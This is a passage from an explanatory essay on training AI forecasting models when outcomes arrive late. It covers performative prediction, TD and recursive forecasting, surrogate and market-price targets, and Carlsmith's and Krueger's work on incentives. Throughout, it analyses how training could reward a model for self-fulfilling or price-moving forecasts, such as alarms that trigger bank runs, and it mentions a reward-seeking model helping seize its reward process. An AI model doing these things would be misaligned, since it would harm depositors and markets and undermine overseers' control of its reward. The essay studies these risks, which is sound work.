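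Unstable runs collapsed after 32 to 320 updates, and some improved first. Halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse, unless it made the run stable. At a given learning rate, the runs that collapsed did so after the same number of updates, whatever the interval. Song and colleagues therefore warn that a long period of improvement doesn't show that a run is stable.

Reweighting an output may not be enough, because the credit assigned to it can also be out of date. Suppose the old model ran a useful search for a bank's loan losses but then misread the results and made a poor forecast. The search gets a penalty, even if the new model would have read the results correctly. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this "advantage staleness", where the advantage is how much better an output did than expected.

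The method also reweights the later steps when it estimates how useful an earlier step was. This raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% on maths problems and from 40.8% to 44.6% on questions that required searching Wikipedia. On one maths test, training stayed stable with a lag of 64 updates.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) reduce the lag itself. Some of it builds up while the model writes an output, and the rest while the finished output waits in a queue. When the queue gets too long, their system discards outputs based on how long they have waited and how much the model has changed since it began writing them. Average accuracy on six sets of maths problems was 41.1% when training without lag, 36.3% with an unmanaged queue and 41.3% with their system. Discarding outputs by age alone gave 39.2%.

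A forecasting developer could not use this solution directly, because a shorter queue would not make events resolve sooner. Discarding the oldest forecasts would remove the long-range questions from training. He and colleagues warn of a similar bias in asynchronous training, where dropping late outputs favours short answers.

### From training steps to months

These experiments measure lag by the number of training updates, each of which takes seconds or minutes. An update took about 26 seconds in one of Li and colleagues' setups and about four minutes in Hu and colleagues' maths runs. At four minutes each, a lag of 64 updates is only about four hours.

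The number of updates in a one-year delay depends on the developer's schedule. FutureWorld updates its models once a day, which would make 365 updates in a year, within the range He and colleagues tested. A system that updated every four minutes would make about 130,000.

If Song and colleagues' pattern continued to 365 updates, the learning rate would have to be about eleven times smaller than for 32 updates. An unstable run with one update a day could also improve for months before collapsing at update 320. Both figures are extrapolations, and they may understate the difficulty. In their experiments, the lag returned to zero each time the machines received a new copy of the model, whereas a forecast with a one-year delay is always a year old when its outcome arrives.

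The number of updates is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, because a thousand small updates may change it less than ten large ones. None of these experiments covers the case where a developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch.

### How credit reaches a successor

Reweighting is only one way for an old forecast to affect a later model.

| Route | What it can carry | What it cannot carry |
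|---|---|---|
| Reweighted policy gradient | The forecast's reward, including any reward for influence | Much credit for outputs that the new model would rarely produce |
| Continuing from the same weights | Habits that earlier updates reinforced | Credit from outcomes that have not arrived |
| Imitating old forecasts that scored well | Their probabilities, reasoning and searches | Information about why they scored well |
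| Supervised training on old questions and outcomes | How often such events happened, including any effect of published forecasts | A preference for forecasts that caused their outcomes |

If each version starts from the previous version's weights, habits can carry over before any long-range question resolves. Suppose the first version learns to make alarming forecasts on one-week questions because they cause quick withdrawals and so earn good scores. The second and third versions start with that habit and may also apply it to twelve-month questions. When the twelve-month outcomes arrive, they affect the model only if the developer trains on them.

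A developer can train the new model to imitate old forecasts that scored well, as EvoForesight does, without using an importance ratio. These forecasts may include some that caused the outcomes they predicted.

Imitation can also bring back behavior that later training had removed. Suppose the first version of the model gave an 80% forecast to one bank in five, and the third version gives it to one in a hundred. Reweighting would multiply the reward for that forecast by the importance ratio, 0.05. Imitation gives the old forecast full weight, however unlikely the new model is to produce it.

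Supervised training on outcomes doesn't need the old forecast. The developer gives the new model the original question and the news from day 0, then trains it toward the recorded outcome. This works even if the new model has nothing in common with the old one. As with backtests, if a published forecast influenced the outcome, the new model learns from the influenced outcome, but the training doesn't favour the forecast that influenced it.

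Choosing a successor by its track record is another route, like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested.

### Repeated retraining and the stable point

With supervised retraining, each version learns from outcomes that the previous version may have affected. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it fits the outcomes of its own deployment at least as well as any other model would. Retraining a stable model on those outcomes produces the same model.

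Suppose the probability of an event is 20% plus half of the published forecast. The model's first version learned from events before anyone published forecasts, so it forecasts 20%. Publishing that forecast raises the event rate to 30%, which becomes the second version's forecast.

| Version | Forecast | Resulting event rate | Expected Brier score | Time with a one-month delay | Time with a two-year delay |
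|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.220 | Start | Start |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 0.230 | 1 month | 2 years |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% | 0.235 | 2 months | 4 years |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.8% | 0.238 | 3 months | 6 years |
| 5 | 38.8% | 39.4% | 0.239 | 4 months | 8 years |
| 6 | 39.4% | 39.7% | 0.239 | 5 months | 10 years |

The stable point is 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. In general, if the event rate is *a* + *εp*, where *p* is the forecast and *ε* is the strength of the feedback, the stable point is *a*/(1 − *ε*). Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable point by *ε*, which is one half here.

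Five rounds take five months with a one-month delay and ten years with a two-year delay, but both lead toward the same 40%. Retraining more often would not help, because with a two-year delay, a model retrained in month 30 can learn only from forecasts made by month 6. The end point is the same only if people respond to forecasts in the same way throughout the ten years, as Perdomo and colleagues assume in their model.

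This process does not reward influence. The expected Brier score gets worse as the forecasts approach 40%, because an event with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance. The best possible expected score is 0.200, which comes from always publishing 0%. That forecast would be wrong, since the event would still happen 20% of the time, but publishing it would make the event less likely. Policy-gradient training on the published forecasts' scores would move the forecasts down toward 0%, while supervised retraining moves them up toward 40%.

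Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows that a reward for influence can also favour exaggeration. Suppose one side of a coin has a 60% chance of landing face up without feedback, and the feedback strength is 0.25. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the probability it produces. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which raises the probability only to 65% but makes the coin easier to predict.

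*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) calculates how a limited number of outcomes affects retraining. The initial gap between the forecast and the stable point shrinks each round, as in the table, but random error remains no matter how many rounds there are. By the paper's formula, with 1,000 independent questions per round, the forecasts in the example would keep fluctuating around 40% by about 1.8 percentage points.

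A longer delay can reduce this error if each round includes more questions. A developer who asks 1,000 questions a month has 24,000 after two years, which would reduce the fluctuation to about 0.4 points. The improvement would be smaller if the same shocks affected many of the questions. Kabra and Patel also show that limiting how far each new model can move from the last one can remove the error over time.

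Retraining does not always settle on a stable forecast. In this example, it would move away from the stable point if a ten-point rise in the forecast raised the event rate by more than ten points. There may also be no single stable forecast. Farina and Perdomo give an example that would apply to a bank that regulators rescued whenever the forecast chance of failure was above 50%, and that failed otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest outcome would alternate between 0% and 100% and be wrong every time. With a two-year delay, each wrong forecast would last two years. Training on all past outcomes instead brings the forecast close to 50%.

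### When people react to older forecasts

So far, each event rate has depended only on the current forecast. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) studies cases where the rate also depends on the effects of earlier models. For example, some people may learn about a new model late and keep reacting to the old one. A bank might also still be short of the deposits it lost after the first model's forecast. A retired model can therefore affect the outcomes used to train later ones.

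In one of their models, people adjust gradually. Suppose the event rate moves only halfway each round toward the rate that the current forecast would eventually produce. The first forecast, 20%, would eventually raise the rate to 30%, but after one round the rate is only 25%. Retraining each round then gives forecasts of 25%, 28.8%, 31.6%, 33.7% and 35.3%. The stable point is still 40%, but after five rounds the forecast is 4.7 points away, compared with 0.6 if the rate adjusted fully each round.

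The length of a round also matters. If people take six months to adjust, a one-month question captures only part of their response, while a two-year question can capture nearly all of it. Brown and colleagues test a similar idea by retraining the model only after people have adjusted to it. When several groups respond at different speeds, this requires fewer retraining rounds but takes about as long overall.

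Lasting effects can also prevent retraining from settling. In one example, each outcome equals 1 plus *ε* times the previous outcome plus *ε* times the current prediction. Retraining settles only if *ε* is below 0.5, but it would settle for any *ε* below 1 if the outcome didn't depend on the previous one. If *ε* is 0.6, each change in the prediction is 20% larger than the one before. Unlike a probability, the outcome here can grow without limit, but the example shows how the effects of past and present models can add up.

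Averaging over models can still give a stable result in these cases. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem about learners with low regret to outcomes that depend on every model deployed so far.

### When the stable point moves

A long delay causes a different problem if outside conditions keep changing. Suppose the 20% base rate in the earlier example rises by *v* percentage points a month, the delay is *d* months and the feedback strength is *ε*. The model always forecasts the most recent event rate available, which is *d* months old.

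The lag behind the stable point follows in three steps:

1. The stable point is the base rate divided by 1 − *ε*, so it rises by *v*/(1 − *ε*) a month, or *vd*/(1 − *ε*) during one delay.
2. Over the same period, retraining closes a fraction 1 − *ε* of the gap between the forecast and the stable point.
3. The gap stops growing when retraining closes as much as the drift adds, which means (1 − *ε*) × gap = *vd*/(1 − *ε*). The gap is therefore *vd*/(1 − *ε*)².

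With a drift of 0.1 points a month, a two-year delay and a feedback strength of 0.5, the gap between the forecast and the stable point is 0.1 × 24/0.5² = 9.6 points. To check this, suppose the base rate is 20% today, so the stable point is 40% and the forecast is 30.4%. The event rate is then 20% + 0.5 × 30.4% = 35.2%, which becomes the forecast two years later. By then the base rate is 22.4% and the stable point is 44.8%, so the gap is still 9.6 points.

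The forecast is closer to the actual event rate than to the stable point, because a low forecast lowers the event rate. Its error is *vd*/(1 − *ε*), or 4.8 points here.

| Delay | Feedback strength | Gap to the stable point | Gap to the actual event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 1 month | 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 24 months | 0 | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
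| 24 months | 0.25 | 4.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 9.6 points | 4.8 points |

Both gaps grow in proportion to the delay, and feedback makes them larger. They also take time to develop. With a two-year delay and a feedback strength of 0.5, a model that starts at the stable point is 4.8 points behind after two years, 7.2 after four and 8.4 after six. After a one-off shock, by contrast, retraining eventually catches up.

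The formula assumes that outcomes are the model's only source of information about the drift. A model given current news might adjust its forecasts for rising interest rates before any outcomes arrive. It would then lag only behind changes it could not infer from the news, possibly including changes in how people respond to its forecasts.

*Partially Performative Prediction* covers feedback combined with outside change, but not delay. Its bound on the regret from repeated retraining depends on the total distance the stable point moves. If each round lasts one delay, applying that bound to the bank example gives an average regret per round of at most a constant times *vd*/(1 − *ε*)², which is also the expression for the gap.

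Outside causes help retraining settle by weakening the feedback, but they can also make it harder by moving the stable point. The paper's simulations use credit records from 30,000 people, with an invented rule for how applicants respond to the model. When the outside causes stayed fixed, giving them more weight reduced regret, which was lowest when the model had no influence at all. More weight increased regret when the outside causes changed at random every round.

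## Can a forecast be rewarded before its outcome is known?

To avoid training on year-old forecasts, a developer can score each forecast against something that becomes known sooner than the outcome, such as the model's own later forecast, an early sign of trouble at the bank, or a market price. Changing the target also changes which kinds of influence training can reward.

### Learning from the next forecast

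Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains each estimate toward the one that follows it. The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate in the current situation, V(s′) is the estimate in the next one, *r* is any reward that arrives in between, *γ* is the discount, and *α* sets how far each update moves the estimate. For a forecast, *r* is 0 until the event resolves, and *γ* is 1 if there is no discounting. The rule then moves each forecast part of the way toward the next one, and the last forecast part of the way toward the outcome.

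Suppose the model again forecasts a 30% chance of failure on day 0, 50% in month six and 80% in month ten, and the bank fails in month eleven. If *α* is 0.5, the day-0 forecast moves halfway to 50% in month six, five months before the failure. The month-six forecast moves halfway to 80% in month ten, and the month-ten forecast moves halfway to 100% when the bank fails. The table continues the calculation for two more banks that go through the same three situations and also fail.

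| | Day 0 | Month 6 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| After the first bank | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| After the second bank | 52.5% | 77.5% | 95% |
| After the third bank | 65% | 86.3% | 97.5% |

The first bank's failure directly changes only the month-ten forecast. It affects the month-six forecast through the second bank and the day-0 forecast through the third. This doesn't have to take three years, because a developer who follows many banks will usually have some that are reaching month six or month ten.

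Training on the outcome alone would have moved the day-0 forecast to 65% after one bank, but not until month eleven. TD learning starts sooner, but it passes any errors in the later forecasts back to the early ones until enough outcomes have corrected them.

The standard TD update treats the later forecast as a fixed target, so, like a supervised update, it doesn't favour forecasts that influenced their targets. A policy gradient could favour them if the developer penalised the gap between the two forecasts. The day-0 forecast would then score better if publishing it pulled the month-six forecast toward it.

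### Recursive forecasting

Another way to reward a forecast immediately is to grade the work behind it. Han and colleagues note that a live system from the company UniPat AI uses rubrics to score the forecasting process instead of the outcome. A forecast can't earn this reward by bringing about the event it predicts, such as a bank run, though it might earn it by looking well researched.

*Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, addresses a similar problem. Arun imagines a model called Requiem that makes excellent one-month forecasts. Its developers always rewarded it soon after it answered, so they could check only its short-range forecasts against real events. When they ask in August about a November election, it gives polished reasoning that would impress a grader but turns out to be wrong. The model may be able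 to forecast three months ahead, but its training never rewarded accuracy at that range.

The proposal replaces the three-month forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts:

- **August 7.** The model predicts what it will say on September 7.
- **September 7.** The model predicts what it will forecast on October 7. The developer scores the August answer against this one.
- **October 7.** The model forecasts the election itself, and the developer scores the September answer.
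- **November 7.** The result is known, and the developer scores the October forecast.

The argument for expecting unbiased forecasts works backwards from the election. In October, the model's reward depends on the real result, so its best strategy is an honest forecast. In September, its best strategy is to predict that honest October forecast. If a debate is equally likely to leave the October forecast at 40% or 80%, the best September forecast under a squared penalty is 60%, which is also the best forecast of the election. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model could foresee a mistake in its October forecast, it would also have a reason to avoid it in October.

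This has the same structure as TD learning, but Arun mainly wants to draw out an ability the model already has. The method might therefore work before any training, if the model believes the developer will actually score it this way. The proposal includes no experiments, and none appear to have been published since. For questions that have resolved since a model's knowledge cutoff, a backtest already provides the true outcome.

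The chain of forecasts needs a true outcome at the end. Without one, a model that forecast 50% every month would get a perfect score, because each forecast would match the next. Biases can also add up along the chain. Suppose an optimistic bias adds three points to every forecast, on top of any bias carried back from the next one. The October forecast is then three points too high, the September forecast six and the August forecast nine. Arun expects training to correct this, since each step produces a visible error.

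Laboratory markets offer a loose comparison. Evans, Hommes and McGough (2022) studied whether asset prices are more stable when traders look further ahead. They found that when everyone forecast over short horizons, prices departed far and persistently from those that rational expectations would produce. With even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters, prices converged to the rational-expectations level. However, the participants' forecasts helped set the prices, whereas a forecasting model whose answers stayed private would not affect the outcome.

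Arun also warns about tampering with measurements. Suppose developers ask which method of auditing AI models will work best, and judge the methods on test models with deliberate flaws. The forecaster then has a reason to name a method that does well on those models, even if it would miss real problems. The final reward is also unreliable if an AI system could take control of how developers calculate it, so the proposal suits events that resolve well before that could happen.

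### What the chain does to influence

Recursive forecasting does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Arun gives the example of several AI companies that ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious for six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides it can't slow down alone, and speeds up too. The problem could be worse if the system also acts in the world between forecasts.

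Scoring each forecast against the next one, and the last against the outcome, changes which kinds of influence are rewarded. With a squared penalty, a forecast's expected penalty is its squared distance from the average next forecast, plus the variance of the next forecast. Suppose an honest forecast of a bank failure is 60% today and will be either 40% or 80% next month, with equal chances. Today's expected penalty is 0.04. Next month's forecast is scored on the outcome, and its expected penalty is 0.24 or 0.16, which averages 0.20. The two penalties add up to 0.24, the expected Brier score of a 60% forecast scored directly on the outcome, so this method splits that score between the two dates.

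If each forecast receives only its own part, an early forecast is rewarded for making the next forecast easier to predict, not for making the bank's outcome more certain. A forecast that held the bank's chance of failure at 50% until next month would get no penalty, even though the outcome would be as uncertain as possible. Only the last forecast in the chain would be rewarded for pushing the bank toward certain failure or certain survival. If the developer instead credited each forecast with all the later scores, early forecasts would again be rewarded for this too.

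A forecast can also score better by making the next one less accurate. Suppose a published 60% forecast starts withdrawals that the bank can survive, but next month's model wrongly treats them as signs of insolvency. If the model then forecasts 60% instead of 20%, the penalty on the first forecast falls from 0.16 to zero. When the bank survives, the outcome penalises the last forecast in the chain. Training should gradually correct the later forecasts, which would remove this reward from the earlier ones.

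### Spotify's 60-day reward

Spotify has tested early rewards on a large scale. It wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, so its long-term reward counts how many days someone listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A system that waited for this reward would learn nothing about a new podcast for two months.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from each day of listening as it arrives. A Bayesian filter starts with the listening patterns of older shows, including how well listening on one day predicts listening on another. Each new day of data updates the filter's estimate of a show's 60-day total and narrows the uncertainty around it. The bandit algorithm then draws a plausible value for each show from these estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw, so shows with uncertain prospects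 are still sometimes recommended.

How much early signals help depends on what Zhang and colleagues call the value of progressive feedback. It measures how much those signals reduce uncertainty about a show's average reward, beyond what completed 60-day records already reveal. If the value is *v*, their upper limit on regret is multiplied by e^(−*v*), apart from a small rounding error, so a value of 0.7 roughly halves the limit. If the early signal predicts the reward perfectly, the system learns as if there were no delay.

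In simulations based on the listening records of 200 shows, the system did almost as well as an imaginary one that received all 60 days of data immediately. A system that used only whether people returned the next day did badly, and its regret kept growing even after the 60-day rewards would have arrived. Next-day listening was a poor proxy for whether people would stay with a show.

The filter also needed good historical data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the patterns learned from older shows with uninformative starting assumptions, the system did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. Early signals were useful because Spotify already had millions of completed records showing what usually followed them.

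Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test in a recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked podcasts by expected long-term listening, but the control version could learn only from discoveries at least 60 days old. The new version also used the incomplete records of more recent discoveries. It did not explore deliberately, so the test measured the value of the early signals, not of the whole bandit algorithm.

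| Change from the control version, per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

The number of recommendations barely changed, so the improvement came from choosing better shows. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for all users. The results are strong evidence that early signals can replace much of a long wait when past outcomes show how to interpret them. Influence is intended here, because Spotify recommends podcasts to change what people listen to.

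### When an early sign stands in for the outcome

Medical researchers call an early measurement of this kind a surrogate outcome. Zhang and colleagues give the example of using cholesterol levels to judge a treatment meant to prevent heart disease. Researchers can replace the final outcome with the surrogate, use the surrogate to fill in missing outcomes, or model the two together. Spotify's filter is closest to the last approach.

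A surrogate can safely replace the outcome only if a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome. A surrogate that predicted the outcome well in past data is not enough, because a drug could lower cholesterol without preventing heart disease, or prevent heart disease through a mechanism that doesn't affect cholesterol.

Deposit withdrawals are an obvious surrogate for the bank's failure. Suppose half of the banks that lost a tenth of their deposits in one month failed within the year, compared with 5% of other banks. Most of those withdrawals happened because depositors had learned of real losses. Now suppose the model publishes a 50% forecast of failure for a sound bank, and the forecast itself makes depositors withdraw a tenth of their money.

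If the developer scores the forecast against the failure rate that withdrawals usually imply, the target rises from 5% to 50%, and the squared penalty for a 50% forecast falls from 0.20 to zero within a month. This early reward comes entirely from moving the surrogate. On the final outcome, the penalty would be 0.25 whether the bank failed or survived, so causing withdrawals would not have reduced it.

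A joint model could eventually learn that withdrawals caused by forecasts are less serious than withdrawals caused by losses. It would first need completed outcomes from banks with published forecasts, and those outcomes take a year here. A delay model has the same requirement when forecasts change the timing of events.

### Using prices as targets

A prediction market can provide a probability while a question is still open. Levy trained small language models on 512 open Polymarket questions, using the current market price as the target. The score measures agreement with the market, and higher is better. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to about −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62 on the same test. These scores don't show which model was better at predicting the events.

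Prices can be much less noisy than outcomes. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and the market price is off by five percentage points. Matching that accuracy by averaging outcomes would typically take 84 similar events.

To test how much this noise matters, Levy used school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model trained on the true answers, while others trained on a random 0 or 100, with the true answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of problems right, compared with an average of 65% for the models trained on random results. Training only on the answer format gave about 67.5%, so training on the noisy rewards was usually worse than teaching the format alone.

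When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, the models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Turtel and colleagues successfully trained a larger model on outcomes, so this failure is not general. In October 2026, Levy added that dividing rewards by their spread, a step in the training method, had probably weakened the outcome-based results.

A model trained only to match market prices will struggle to beat the market. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using prices alongside outcomes. It describes an earlier method that counted a forecast as correct if it was between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

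### Later prices and later forecasts

Lee and colleagues also consider training on a price recorded after the forecast is made but before the outcome is known. Their example is a rocket launch that depends on an earlier test. Suppose the test has a 70% chance of success, and the launch has an 80% chance if the test succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails. Before the test, the chance of a successful launch is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. After a successful test, the price should rise to about 80%.

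The later price no longer depends on how well traders judged the test, but it is still less noisy than the launch result. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the later price was sometimes a better target than either the original price or the outcome. The outcome was best when there were many similar events to learn from, because averaging over them reduces the noise in outcomes but not the errors traders share.

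If no market covers the question, the developer can score the model's forecast against one it makes later. A forecast made a month later can teach the model something new because it can include a month of news. This works only if the later forecasts are reasonably accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest it even for questions that may never have a clear answer, such as whether ChatGPT improved English education, though there would then be no final outcome to correct errors in the later forecasts.

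A prediction market's price can move even when nothing about the event has changed. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a platform whose users could donate their winnings to charity. In randomly chosen markets, they bet enough to move the price five points up or down. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders or with an outside source of probabilities. A follow-up using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

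Those experiments used bets, not published forecasts, but traders might also respond to a forecast from a model with a good record. Suppose a market correctly puts the bank's chance of failure at 20%. The model publishes a forecast, and within a week the price moves three-quarters of the way toward it. Depositors do nothing, so the real chance of failure stays at 20%.

| Published forecast | Price a week later | Squared gap from the later price | Reward for beating the old price | Expected Brier score on the outcome |
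|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 35% | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

If the price had not moved, the 60% forecast would have had a squared gap of 0.16 instead of 0.01. Moving the price therefore removes most of the penalty for being wrong. If traders fully followed the forecast, every forecast would get a perfect score.

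The fourth column shows a more harmful reward function, which rewards the model for predicting the later price better than the old price did. The reward equals the squared gap between the old price and the later price, minus the squared gap between the forecast and the later price. The correct forecast gets zero reward, and the most exaggerated forecast gets the most. The developer gets feedback in a week instead of a year, but it rewards the model for moving the price, whether or not the bank fails.

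Levy avoided this problem by recording each price when collecting the news for the question, before the model answered. A developer who wants to use a later price could keep the forecast private until the week is over. Hiding a forecast for a week is much less of a drawback than hiding it until the bank's fate is known, although readers would get a week-old forecast. Lee and colleagues also warn that outsiders could manipulate a market to bias the models that train on it.

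### Rewards that change as the consequences appear

A developer could also reward a forecast immediately, based on a best guess about the outcome, and revise the reward as more information arrives. This would keep training fast while still using the final outcome. The table applies this method to the 30% forecast for the bank that failed. Each reward is the negative of the expected Brier score, given the developer's latest estimate of the chance of failure.

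| When | Estimated chance of failure | Reward for the forecast | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 20% | −0.17 | |
| Month 6 | 50% | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Month 11 | 100% (the bank has failed) | −0.49 | −0.20 |

The first reward and the two corrections add up to −0.49, the same reward the forecast would have received after an eleven-month wait. Revision can also take back a reward that a forecast earned by influencing an early measurement. Suppose an 80% forecast causes a panic that raises the developer's estimate from 20% to 70%. The forecast's reward improves from −0.52 to −0.22. If the bank then survives, the final reward is −0.64, so a correction of −0.42 more than cancels the gain. If the forecast causes the bank to fail, the final reward rises to −0.04 and the forecast keeps the full benefit of its influence.

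In practice, the corrections do not add up this neatly, because the model changes between them. In the months before the bank is known to have survived, the early reward may teach the model to make alarming forecasts about many other banks. The later correction applies to one stored forecast, which the current model might no longer produce. If the developer has meanwhile trained a successor to imitate forecasts with high early scores, correcting the old reward will not change the successor unless the developer retrains it.

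The developer also has to decide when to stop revising. Stopping in month six would favour influence that acts quickly, as an early training cut-off would, although slower influence could still receive credit if it changed the developer's estimate before then.

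## Do long delays protect against rewarding influence?

A developer who gives no early rewards and waits to see whether the bank fails may gain some safety. Training might end before the twelve months are up, so the forecast would never be rewarded. If training continues, the rise in interest rates and many other events will have obscured the forecast's effect by the time it is scored. The developer will have had most of a year to notice the withdrawals, and the model will have had few chances to learn from similar forecasts. A forecaster could plausibly stay in use for years without learning that alarming forecasts are rewarded.

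That is a reasonable case, but each part of it depends on conditions that developers can change, sometimes without meaning to.

### When training ends before the outcome

The firmest part of the case for long delays is that an update can depend only on things that have already happened when the developer applies it, so it can't reward a forecast for a bank failure that comes later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, uses this point to define the "incentivized episode". This is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, as in Carlsmith's example, the incentivized episode can last six months at most, because no update responds to anything that happens more than six months after an action.

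Only forecasts made on the first day have the full six months to resolve. If the model makes forecasts at a steady rate throughout the run, five-sixths of its one-month questions resolve before training ends, along with half of its three-month questions and none of its twelve-month ones. The bank forecast would receive no reward, even if it scared many depositors.

But the six-month limit applies to a single training run, and a developer who stores the forecasts can use them in the next one. Suppose the model's forecast is published on 1 January, training ends in July and the bank fails in December. The following January, the developer trains a successor to imitate old forecasts that scored well. The successor's updates then depend on the bank's failure, which came eleven months after the forecast. The cut-off prevents this only if the developer never scores the stored forecasts, either because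 they discard them or because they use the outcomes purely as evidence about the world, as Bengio and colleagues propose.

Successor models may also inherit habits that late outcomes never reinforced. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers specify for today's language models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though developers present their specifications as provisional. OpenAI, for instance, writes its specification for the next zero to three months. The argument is about deliberate design, but a habit of raising alarms that a model learned from one-week questions could persist in much the same way.

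Waiting a year for each outcome before rewarding the forecast also stretches the incentivized episode to a year, which gives the model more time to benefit from influencing the outcome. Carlsmith points out that a reward-seeking model trained on month-long episodes would have an incentive to support any attempt to seize the reward process that brought it reward within the month. Likewise, a forecaster scored after a year can gain from slow effects of its influence, such as lenders gradually withdrawing, that would come too late to help a forecaster scored the next day. Carlsmith more tentatively suggests that long episodes make a model more likely to develop goals that extend past the end of the episode, because it gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences.

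So if the reward never arrives, delay protects completely. If the reward does arrive, a longer delay lets more kinds of influence earn it.

### A fainter and slower reward

Late rewards are at least harder to learn from. In the earlier dilution example, detecting a forecast's effect took about 36 times as many forecasts for 36-month questions as for one-month ones.

A large system can supply that many. FutureWorld keeps 500 questions a day. A system of that size that published half its forecasts would collect the 5,000 it needed for one-month questions in ten days and have the outcomes a month later. For 36-month questions it would need about 178,000, which would take a year to collect and another three years to resolve. On these assumptions, the longer delay means that a clear signal arrives after about four years instead of about six weeks.

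A four-year delay protects less than its length suggests, because a policy gradient follows the average of whatever scores it has. Even a faint reward for influence shifts the model a little, though with a lot of noise around the shift. The noise affects accuracy too. Dilution can even shrink the reward for a small gain in accuracy more than the reward for influence, so a developer who relies on dilution may lose more of the accuracy signal than of the influence signal.

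Dilution may not help at all when withdrawals prompt more withdrawals, or when a run causes the bank to fail in the first week. But delay does leave fewer chances for learning to build on itself, because each round of retraining has to wait for new outcomes. A habit that takes many rounds to develop might therefore never form, unless the model can learn it from questions that resolve sooner.

### A game against one's own past

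Krueger and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on learned influence, testing which training methods teach a model to give up reward now for reward later. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each step against its own previous move, so its choice at one step can help or exploit the agent at the next.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
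|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers today's reward by 0.5 and raises tomorrow's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 a day, and an agent that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount so that training credited each move only with that day's reward, which is always higher for defecting. If an agent learned to cooperate anyway, training had reinforced effects beyond the horizon the researchers intended. A forecaster would be doing something similar if it published an alarm that scored badly but made its next forecast about the same bank easier.

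Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient almost never learned to cooperate. Carlsmith suggests this is probably because the update favours the better action in the agent's current situation and does not credit the earlier behaviour that produced that situation. Carlsmith is unsure whether this always holds. If the agent can't tell whether yesterday's agent cooperated, an unexpectedly good reward might reinforce whatever it happened to do today, at least early in training.

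Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Agents trained this way often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's policy gradient still used only the current day's reward. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents, and cooperation was more common in larger populations and when replacement happened more often.

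It even appeared when selection happened after every step, which is odd because selection then has no longer a horizon than the policy gradient. Krueger and colleagues suspect this is because an agent that cooperates today probably cooperated yesterday too, so it is receiving the benefit when selection happens.

They tested two other methods to separate this explanation from the effect of a longer horizon. One replaced population-based selection with a second policy gradient and summed the reward over a set number of recent steps. It led to cooperation only when it counted more than one step, as expected if the horizon mattered.

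The other was Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and involves no selection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and the behaviour lasted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. Because the agent usually repeated its previous move, its averages gave most weight to cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. The researchers had to give the agent one artificial memory of defecting with a poor result and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without a start like this, it always learned to defect.

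In a second setting, simulated news recommenders could change their audience. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change only if they were more than 60% accurate. So if a weak forecaster shows no sign of learning to influence events, that may be poor evidence that a stronger one won't.

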